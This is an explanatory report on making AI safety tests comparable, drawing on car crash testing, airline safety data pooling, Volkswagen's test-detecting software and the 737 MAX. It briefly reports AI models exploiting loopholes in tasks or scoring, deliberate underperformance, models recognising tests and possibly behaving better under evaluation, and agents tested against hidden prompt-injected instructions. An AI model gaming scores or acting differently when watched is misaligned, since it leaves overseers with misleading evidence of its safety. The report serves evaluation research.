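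The best evidence that the ratings caused carmakers to build safer cars comes from the small overlap test, which at first hit only the driver's side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. Carmakers had evidently responded to the test, but several had strengthened only the side it measured. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017.

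A safety test can also become less useful as products get better at passing it. In the US government's older frontal crash test, the full width of the car hits a wall. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* reports that only 6 per cent of a sample of belted occupants seriously injured in frontal crashes had been in an impact like that. The share would probably have been higher decades earlier, because cars then protected people less well in such crashes. Somebody has to keep studying the remaining deaths and designing new tests for the crashes that cause them.

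### Airlines that pooled their data

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission responded with a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, says the rate was originally measured in fatal accidents per million flight hours. The government and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to meet the goal. Its members included Boeing and Airbus, the airlines, the pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes its methods in AeroSafety World (2007).

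The team began with crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Analysts took ten well-documented accidents, wrote out the chain of events in each, and listed 106 interventions that might have broken those chains. They scored each intervention for effectiveness, and a second group assessed whether it was affordable, technically possible and achievable without lengthy rule-making. The interventions that passed became projects with named organisations, dates and costs. Each member sent officials senior enough to commit it to action, but membership and compliance stayed voluntary. By October 2007 the team had developed 65 projects and completed 40.

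The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) measures risk by the share of people on board who die in each accident. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one full planeload, and an accident that kills half of them counts as half. By this measure, 65 accidents total 13.9 planeloads.

The team reported a 73 per cent reduction in risk by the end of the 2007 fiscal year, slightly short of the goal. Its own analysts produced this figure by estimating how much of the danger in past accidents the team's projects had removed. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports an 83 per cent fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities along with the team.

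Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. Arnold Barnett, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has found that the risk of death per boarding falls by about 7 per cent a year, as MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports. At that rate, a risk of 100 drops to 48 after ten years, whereas the FAA's figure implies a drop to 17. The safety team can therefore claim some of the difference, though the calculation is rough. Its work also spread abroad, so it may have contributed to the worldwide trend too. But the team started after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely by chance alone.

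According to FLYING's *Have FAA/Industry Safety Efforts Worked?*, a similar partnership for private flying produced no significant improvement in the fatal accident rate. The comparison is imperfect because a few dozen airlines can order all their pilots to follow a new procedure, while private flying has no equivalent chain of command.

Pooling data helped the airlines find problems that no company would easily have seen alone. Aircraft carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Reports from many airlines showed that it sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were learning to ignore it. The safety team changed the conditions that set it off, and reports of nuisance alarms fell.

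Companies share such reports partly because the public can't see them. In August 2025, the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* proposed to protect a newer pool of safety information from public disclosure indefinitely, including whether each company had adopted the recommended changes. The agency argued that companies would otherwise share less. The protection would not cover reports of falsification, crime or reckless conduct. The agency's argument is reasonable, but the protection would prevent outsiders from checking whether a particular airline had made the recommended changes.

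Pooled data can also go unused. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The federal accident investigators' report, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (NTSB, 2026), faults the FAA for failing to act on records of repeated close encounters. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports that helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times in the seven years before the crash. It also reports that an automated system flagged 874 risky events in the area over three years, that FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, and that the Army didn't take part in the pooling programme.

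Airlines and the government had shared a great deal of data, but not the ground truth needed to interpret it. The reviewers had no standard definition of when two aircraft were "too close", so they relied on judgement, which made airports hard to compare. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended an objective definition and a public database of encounters.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

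Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the US government's emissions test for years. In the laboratory, each car ran on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds, which made manufacturers' results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. If the readings matched a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

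Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, which the official test did not do. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had paid them to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

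The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Steven Barrett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues estimated that the extra pollution caused about 59 early deaths in the United States by the end of 2015. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty.

The limit on nitrogen oxides was strict, and the laboratory test measured them accurately. Regulators had assumed that a car would behave the same way on the road as in the laboratory, but a company with an incentive to cheat made cars that did not. The European Union has since added tests on ordinary roads, where conditions vary too much for software to rely on a fixed test pattern. Such tests are harder to repeat exactly, so regulators gave up some comparability to make cheating more difficult. AI models can also sometimes recognise a test, even if nobody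 has programmed them to.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX met the applicable standards, but two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. On both flights, one faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

The Democratic majority staff of the House Transportation Committee (2020) investigated the 737 MAX and blamed both Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarises the five factors they identified, including Boeing's faulty assumptions about the MCAS software, a "culture of concealment" and pressure to keep up with a new Airbus model. Boeing assumed that pilots would react correctly to a malfunction within seconds, even if they had never heard of MCAS.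 One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

Under a programme that Congress required, the FAA delegated part of the certification work to Boeing's employees. There are good reasons to delegate, because the people who understand a new aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer, and the government would struggle to hire enough of them. American regulators had delegated such work for decades, including the years when airline deaths fell sharply. But an employee who checks the company's work for the government is still paid by the company. Good Morning America reported that critics saw this as a conflict of interest.

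The FAA's own specialists were less of a safeguard than they should have been because FAA managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to a House committee report quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said of the 737 MAX, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died."

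Volkswagen cheated on a test, whereas Boeing had a large part in deciding whether its own aircraft passed. An outside driver with portable instruments could catch Volkswagen's cheating, but finding a flaw in MCAS before the crashes would have required access to Boeing's designs and simulator results. The American AI developers that signed the September accord are to hire their own auditors, so those auditors will also depend on fees from the companies they examine.

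### Which lessons apply to AI

Crash testing is the closest precedent for a common test of ordinary AI harms. An outside body could run the same test of medication questions on every model, publish the scores without waiting for the developers to agree, and change the questions once every model passed. As with cars, the test would be worth having only if its scores predicted what happened to real people. Developers might improve their models on the tested questions and neglect the rest, as carmakers neglected the passenger's side.

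Checking those predictions would be harder than it was for cars. Police usually know when a driver has died in a crash. A patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin on a model's advice may start bleeding days later, and the doctor who treats the patient may never hear about the model's advice, so somebody would have to follow up with patients and ask.

AI also changes faster than the evidence can accumulate. The boiler formula still describes how steel behaves, and cars stay on the road for many years. Eleven years passed between the first small overlap ratings and Teoh and Monfort's evaluation. An AI developer may replace a model within months, sometimes with one that works differently or has access to new tools. A test that predicted harm from the old model might not predict harm from the new one, so evaluators would need to keep checking it against new evidence.

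For the worst harms that people fear from AI, such as a model helping someone to start a pandemic, there are no past cases to count, and years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. If a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. A country with an excellent standard and a country with a useless one could easily both go a decade without a disaster. Supporters of a standard therefore couldn't point to a long decline in deaths, which was the boiler engineers' best evidence, and critics couldn't treat the lack of a decline as evidence that the standard had failed.

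The airlines' method partly avoids this problem, because it lets people learn from near misses before anyone dies. AI developers could pool cases in which a model evaded a safeguard or gave dangerous help that somebody caught in time. They would first need to agree on what counts as a near miss, which the FAA had still not done for aircraft near Washington. They may also be more reluctant to share than airlines are, since a report of a dangerous ability can reveal a developer's progress to its competitors.

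Developers still could not use near misses to calculate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. The airline analysts could work backwards from complete accidents to find which errors mattered. AI developers would first have to guess the chain of events that would lead to a catastrophe, and a long record of small incidents might include none of those events.

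## Making safety tests comparable across developers

AI developers have no agreed safety test equivalent to the standard crash test for cars. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that without technical standards, assessors design their tests of frontier models differently and their results are hard to compare. Since then, OpenAI, the US standards institute NIST and a network of government AI institutes have published voluntary guidance on what testers should hold fixed and report.

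### What has to match

Testers first have to decide what they want to learn. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three aims: comparing models under equal conditions, finding the most one model can do, and seeing whether a model's safeguards withstand attack. The hospital choosing between Developers A and B wants a fair comparison. A government worried about biological weapons wants to know how much a model could help a determined user, and it could miss this if it gave every model the same simple instructions.

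Next, testers have to record exactly which system they tested. A product name can cover several versions of a model, and many models let the user choose how long the model reasons before answering. The company running the model matters too, since some compress a model's weights to save memory. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance from the network of government institutes, warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Testers also have to record whether the safeguards were on. The hospital should leave them on, because its patients will use the model that way. A tester looking for dangerous abilities may switch them off, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

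The harness can determine whether a model finishes a long task. A patient might mention warfarin at the start of a conversation and ask about ibuprofen twenty messages later. A model whose harness dropped the first message will give worse advice than one whose harness kept it, even if both are equally accurate on drug facts. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in long cyberattack exercises when the harness condensed earlier steps and kept the important details. For comparisons, the company recommends one shared harness, or a fixed set that testers choose in advance. It suggests its own open-source Codex CLI for coding tests. Using Codex CLI would give every developer the same conditions, but it might suit OpenAI's models best.

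Equal treatment is harder to define for elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Instructions that work well for Developer A's model may work poorly for Developer B's, so identical wording could understate what B's model can do. If each developer writes its own instructions, the model whose developer has more engineers to spare may score higher. NAAIMES advises testers to always judge answers by the same rules, but to decide how strictly to standardise the instructions based on the purpose of the test. It also advises them to refine instructions on one set of questions and report results from another set that they haven't looked at, because the instructions may otherwise work well only on the questions used to refine them.

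Testers usually measure the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI wants reports to give the tokens, turns, attempts, time and cost. The number of attempts matters because a model with a 10 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt has a 65 per cent chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts. If each attempt costs $20, an attacker can expect to pay $200 per success. OpenAI recommends reporting this expected cost alongside the success rate, because a low success rate offers little protection if attempts are cheap.

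Developers can also reverse a ranking by choosing a different scoring rule. Suppose Developers A and B each test their model on 1,000 medicine questions. A's model declines to answer 300 of them and gives 35 unsafe answers to the rest, while B's answers everything and gives 40 unsafe answers. A's model has the lower failure rate over all the questions (3.5 per cent against 4 per cent), but the higher rate over the questions each model answered (5 per cent against 4 per cent). A standard that required developers to report "the share of unsafe answers" would allow either figure. The two developers would also need to use the same definition of "unsafe", and the same people or automated judge to apply it.

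The last condition is that testers check their results. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting loopholes in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Two testers who differed only in whether they made this check would have published estimates that differed by more than a factor of two. OpenAI also tells testers to look for questions that appeared in the model's training data, questions with wrong or missing answers, refusals, and deliberate underperformance.

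### Where the published lists differ

The lists agree about most of these conditions. In January 2026 CAISI, part of NIST, issued a draft guide to choosing and running automated benchmarks and to analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES based its own guidance on that draft and added detail for outside evaluators. It asks them to keep full logs of what the model read and wrote, along with the version of the test's code. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends using consistent prompts, keeping test questions out of training data, and distinguishing a model that can't do something from one that refuses to.

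OpenAI's list of what reports should disclose omits the number of test items and a margin of error, although NAAIMES and the Forum both tell testers to account for statistical uncertainty. A developer could follow OpenAI's list and still present a chance difference as a real one.

Developers don't yet report all of these conditions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. Each included useful information that the others left out, but all three lacked detail on elicitation conditions. Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's government AI institute, recommends holding back details that could enable misuse or spoil the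 test. Publishing a set of questions about weapons could do both. To repeat such a test, another tester would have to get the details in confidence.

### How many questions a test needs

Two scores can differ by luck even when every condition matches, because a test contains only a sample of the questions people might ask. If a model fails on a share *p* of all such questions, and the test has *n* independent items, the standard error of its measured failure rate is

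√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate. About 95 per cent of the time, the measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate. The standard error of the difference between two models' rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This table compares a model that fails 5 per cent of the time with one that fails 6 per cent of the time. All figures except the number of items are in percentage points.

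| Items per model | Standard error at 5% | Standard error at 6% | Standard error of the difference | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1.02 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 24,000 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

With 1,000 items per model, the range of plausible differences between the two rates includes zero, so the hospital can't tell which model is safer. With 24,000 items per model, it can be confident that the model with the 5 per cent rate is better on this kind of question. About 8,000 items per model would be enough to detect a true one-point gap at rates like these four times out of five.

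Developers can compare their models more precisely with a small test if they use the same questions. If models A and B both fail on 40 of the same 1,000 questions, A alone fails on another 10, and B alone fails on another 20, their failure rates are 5 and 6 per cent. Much of the luck in choosing the questions affects both models equally and cancels out in the comparison. The standard error of the difference falls from 1.02 points, when each developer writes its own questions, to about 0.55, which is nearly small enough to distinguish the two rates.

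The formula can also make a test look more precise than it is. A developer might produce 1,000 questions by wording each of 100 drug combinations in ten ways. If a model that gets one wording wrong always gets the other nine wrong too, the test has only 100 independent items, and the standard error at 5 per cent is 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.69. Asking the same question repeatedly averages out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add new questions either. Researchers at NIST have analysed the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks using statistical models that separate these sources of variation and estimate how hard each item is.

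Good testing practice also leaves fewer questions for the reported result. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to refine the instructions and only 20 to 30 per cent for the result. A test of 1,000 questions would then have 200 to 300 left, and the standard error for a measured rate of 5 per cent would be roughly 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. A model that answers all 1,000 test questions safely could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the hospital would get 30 unsafe answers to its 10,000 questions each month.

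### When the set-up outweighs the sample

Testing on more tasks does not correct for differences in how the tests are set up. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. OpenAI reports that raising the budget in these tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. If a model completed 40 per cent of 1,000 tasks on the smaller budget, an improvement of that size would raise its score to about 64 per cent, a gap far larger than the standard error of about 1.5 points. A reader who saw both scores without the budgets would think they came from two very different models. Any agreement to stop training at a given score would therefore have to specify the testing budget too.

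### Three attempts to get the same answer

A test is repeatable if the same team can run it again on the same model with the same set-up and get nearly the same result. It is reproducible if another team can get nearly the same result by following the written procedure. AI models make both harder because their answers to the same prompt vary. Testers can reduce the variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. But NAAIMES notes that answers vary even at temperature zero, for reasons such as how a provider groups the requests it processes.

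The government institutes have tested reproducibility directly. Their network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. For a first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two of them:

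| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (first result: 89.9) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The first mathematics results were more than five points apart, although all three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. The teams compared their code and the model's transcripts and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. Correcting these differences reduced Singapore's measured error rate from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent without any change to the model.

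On the reading test, the three institutes' teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent extra time refining its prompts and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave basic instructions. The American score was more than nine points above the British one, a gap many times larger than the stated margins of error. All three teams had tested the same model, but if three developers had published these scores for three products, buyers would have seen a clear ranking.

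For the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Australia and Japan ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests independently, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Repeated runs in English and Japanese gave similar enough results for the network to analyse one run per language. Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests, for which the members agreed on prompts and software in advance. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this spared them much of the work of reconciling results.

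The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore ran tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the other institutes helped to translate and judge. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) caution in *International Joint Testing Exercise* against reading much into small differences, because each model had only 156 tasks per language and a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. For a pass rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is four percentage points.

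In the same exercise, teams from Britain, the European Union and Australia ran cybersecurity tests on two other models. They began with a common set-up of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect, and doubling the token budget barely helped. One model did worse at higher temperatures, but the choice of benchmark made the largest difference. Results on individual tasks were much less predictable than the averages. On one benchmark, a model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others. Each additional attempt made the average more certain up to about the fifth, but later attempts added little certainty.

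Not every detail of a harness matters for every model. But these changes were modest, and the models may have lacked the skill to use a larger budget. The tenfold increase in the British cyber-range tests had a large effect. Developers can't know in advance which details will matter for the next model, so they have good reason to record them all.

The institutes, which don't sell competing models, resolved their differences by showing each other their code and transcripts. If Developers A and B did the same, they would reveal their testing methods to a rival, and perhaps some of what their unreleased models can do.

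### Whether the test measures what its name says

Even if every team gets the same result on a test, the test may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice exam on drug interactions might be reproducible but still a poor test of medical advice, because patients don't list four options or mention every medicine they take. According to the Frontier Model Forum, questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, and some hacking exercises may mostly reward skill at puzzles.

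Safety scores can also reflect competence as well as caution. In the third joint exercise, testers hid malicious instructions in material such as websites and social media profiles, and an agent passed if it did its task without obeying them. Some agents treated the hidden text as ordinary words to copy rather than as an instruction. Such an agent may pass because it is too limited to be fooled, and a more capable successor might fail. Conversely, an agent that tried to do a harmless task failed a safety test because it couldn't work its tools. Seah and colleagues recommend extra measures to separate safety failures from technical ones.

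Standardising a test can reduce its validity. Testers who want quick, consistent scores tend to choose tasks a computer can mark, and NAAIMES warns that these may displace what they wanted to measure. NIST is working on both standardised and tailored tests. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which Defense One (2026) reported on in July, gives all participants common data, metrics and scoring, with test items the models are not supposed to have seen. It starts with image analysis in areas such as genomics and public safety. In August NIST published a draft framework to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". The hospital could use both approaches by asking every bidder for the result of a common medication test and then adding questions from its own wards.

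Recent models also often show signs of recognising that they are in a test. OpenAI reports that in one experiment, the outside evaluator Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of this in 52 per cent of GPT-5.5's samples. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use, just as laboratory tests understated how much Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted on the road. Reading the model's reasoning can't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. A shared test may be especially easy to recognise, since it keeps the same format for years and people discuss it in text that later models train on. Testers can vary the questions and make them resemble real use, but this makes results harder to compare, as it does in road tests of cars.

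### Similar names for different thresholds

Developers who agreed on every detail of a test could still disagree about which result is dangerous. Many publish a safety policy that sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies as they stood that December. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and only seven include a commitment to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. OpenAI and Microsoft both use the names "High" and "Critical" for biological and chemical weapons, but define them differently:

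| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background in creating a known threat | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to someone with a scientific education with a known one |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process for certain threats without human intervention | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person |

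A model might be able to guide an untrained person through making a known biological weapon but not help an expert invent a new one. It would be Critical under Microsoft's definitions. Under OpenAI's, it would be High unless it could also carry out the whole process by itself. The label determines when OpenAI requires full safeguards, which is before release for a High model and also during development for a Critical one. Anthropic's levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. CBRN-3 resembles OpenAI's High, and CBRN-4 concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes.

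The policies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's lowest level covers models that provide only information that is already public, which now includes much that older AI models can explain. The choice of baseline can change the measured effect. If novices complete 5 per cent of a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 15 per cent with today's free models and 18 per cent with a new model, the new model adds 13 points compared with the 2021 tools but 3 points compared with today's free models.

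Both baselines are defensible. A fixed date stops developers from excusing each new model by saying the previous one was nearly as dangerous, while a current baseline gives a better estimate of what one more release would change. If developers published the underlying results for each baseline next to their own labels, a government could apply a single threshold to every developer.

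## How the correct answers for safety tests are produced

Two developers who run the same test under the same conditions can compare their scores only if they also use the same ground truth. The ground truth depends on a written rule, the people who apply it and usually an AI model that imitates their decisions. Developers mostly produce their ground truth separately.

### One label from start to finish

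Take the reply that sends the warfarin patient who asked about ibuprofen to a pharmacist. Before anyone can label it, specialists have to write a rule. A first draft might fail only responses that could seriously harm a patient who follows them, so this reply passes. A stricter draft might also fail any response that leaves out a serious risk, and then the same reply fails. Suppose three specialists each spend two weeks choosing between such drafts and writing examples, which is 240 hours of work. (All the times and costs in this example are invented.)

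Next, someone writes the test question. The question is easier for the model if the patient names both drugs, and harder if the patient mentions "my blood thinner" in passing and asks about a brand of painkiller. At six minutes each, writing 1,000 questions takes 100 hours. Collecting the model's responses takes little time by comparison.

Three annotators then label each response without seeing each other's labels. At two minutes a label, that takes another 100 hours. Suppose two mark the warfarin reply as safe and one marks it as unsafe. The testers could go with the majority or send the reply to adjudication, where senior pharmacists reread it and make a final decision. If the dissenting annotator misread the reply, the pharmacists overrule that label. But if the annotator noticed that the rule ignores patients who can't reach a pharmacist at two in the morning, the pharmacists have to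 rewrite the rule and recheck the labels on similar replies. If 200 responses go to two adjudicators for six minutes each, adjudication takes 40 hours.

People can't repeat all this every time a developer updates its model, so testers usually hand the routine labelling to an automated judge, an AI model that applies the rule to each response. They check the judge by comparing its labels with human labels on responses they didn't use to set it up. If this check takes 120 hours, the whole process takes 600 hours and costs $60,000 at $100 an hour.

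Five developers working alone would spend $300,000 and end up with five sets of labels that don't match. Large developers can easily afford that, but specialists' time is scarce, especially for questions about biological weapons, which few people are qualified to judge. The labelling rule, the questions and the adjudicated examples don't depend on whose model is being tested, so developers could share them and save most of the effort. They duplicate the work partly because each company labels responses by its own usage policy, and partly because sharing its labelled responses would reveal where its model fails.

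Testers may also need fewer questions than they use now. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's score, which cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99 per cent. One wrong label among ten items matters much more than one among 1,000, so it would make sense to spend some of the savings on more careful labelling. Ten items are also too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations.

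### How much annotators agree

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 responses and agree on 85 of them. The first calls 20 unsafe and the second calls 15 unsafe, which fixes the rest of the table:

| | Second says unsafe | Second says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First says unsafe** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **First says safe** | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Agreement of 85 per cent sounds high, but two people who labelled at random in these proportions would often agree too. Both would say "unsafe" 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 per cent of the time and "safe" 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 71 per cent of responses by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

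*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. These annotators were about halfway between the two. Of the 25 responses in the table that at least one annotator called unsafe, they agreed on only 10. Most of their agreement was on responses that were obviously fine.

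Kappa is hard to compare between tests because it depends on how common unsafe responses are. If each annotator had called half the responses unsafe, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Two developers with equally careful annotators could therefore report different kappas only because one has a less safe model. Publishing the whole table would avoid the problem.

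A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. Under a rule that any answer with a disclaimer is safe, two careful annotators will both label bad advice with a disclaimer as safe.

### What a weak judge does to the score

An automated judge can fail in two ways. It can miss unsafe responses, and it can flag acceptable ones. Its recall, *r*, is the share of unsafe responses that it catches, and its false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. If a model's true violation rate is *v*, the judge will report a rate of

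*q* = *rv* + *f*(1 − *v*).

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses 10 per cent of the time and the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe responses. If the judge's recall is 0.65, the measured unsafe rate is 6.5 + 0.9 = 7.4 per cent. If its recall is 0.06, the measured rate is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 per cent. A buyer who mistook these for results from two different models would think one was about five times as safe as the other.

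Those two recall values come from real judges tested in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026). Gao ran four automated judges on 596 responses to harmful requests, each labelled by three people, and took the majority label as correct. One judge, a classifier trained for this task, caught 97 per cent of the harmful responses, but 16.5 per cent of the responses it flagged were harmless. The other three were small general-purpose models with short instructions, and they caught 65, 17 and 6 per cent. Gao didn't tune their instructions or test any of the large commercial models, so these figures are probably a poor guide to the best judges of 2026. They do show that a developer can't assume a judge works without checking it.

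The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is assumed in order to isolate the effect of recall. Gao's figures imply that the judge with a recall of 0.65 actually flagged about one in eight harmless responses. At that false-alarm rate, the judge would report about 18 per cent for the same model instead of 7.4 per cent.

If testers know both error rates, they can estimate the true rate by rearranging the equation:

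*v* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This gives 6.4 / 0.64 = 10 per cent for the judge that reported 7.4 per cent, and 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 per cent for the judge that reported 1.5 per cent. But dividing by 0.05 multiplies any error in the reported rate by 20. With 1,000 responses, the corrected figure would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for the first judge and 7.7 for the second. The second judge misses 94 per cent of the failures, so its verdicts contain little information for any formula to recover.

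Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that flag too many responses: multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This works only if harmful responses are about as common in the new test as in the one used to measure precision. About 45 per cent of Gao's 596 responses were harmful. If a model's true rate were 10 per cent, the trained classifier would report about 24 per cent, and multiplying by its precision of 0.835 would lower that only to 20 per cent. The formula with *r* and *f* would give 10 per cent, provided the two error rates stayed the same.

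A reported rate can also be nearly right because a judge's errors happen to cancel out. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. People had labelled 48 of the responses (4.6 per cent) as harmful, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 45 others, so it reported a rate of 5.6 per cent, only one percentage point too high. It agreed with the human labels on 92 per cent of responses, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.21. The judge that came closest to the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81, answered a yes-or-no question using written criteria.

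The same comparison shows how much the measured rate of harmful responses can depend on the cutoff for calling a response harmful. When a judge rated responses from 1 to 5, counting every 3 or above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only the 5s gave 1.3 per cent. Developers who shared a judge would still have to agree on the cutoff.

### Ground truth that rivals built together

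The fullest example of a shared set of labels is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association whose board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first version. It lists authors from Google, Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, which all develop AI models, as well as academics and a member of the European Commission's AI Office. It lists none from OpenAI or Anthropic, though it thanks an OpenAI employee for feedback. The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency, also helped with the benchmark. Anyone could join the working group, which made design decisions by consensus.

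The group wrote one rule for each of 12 hazard categories:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy |
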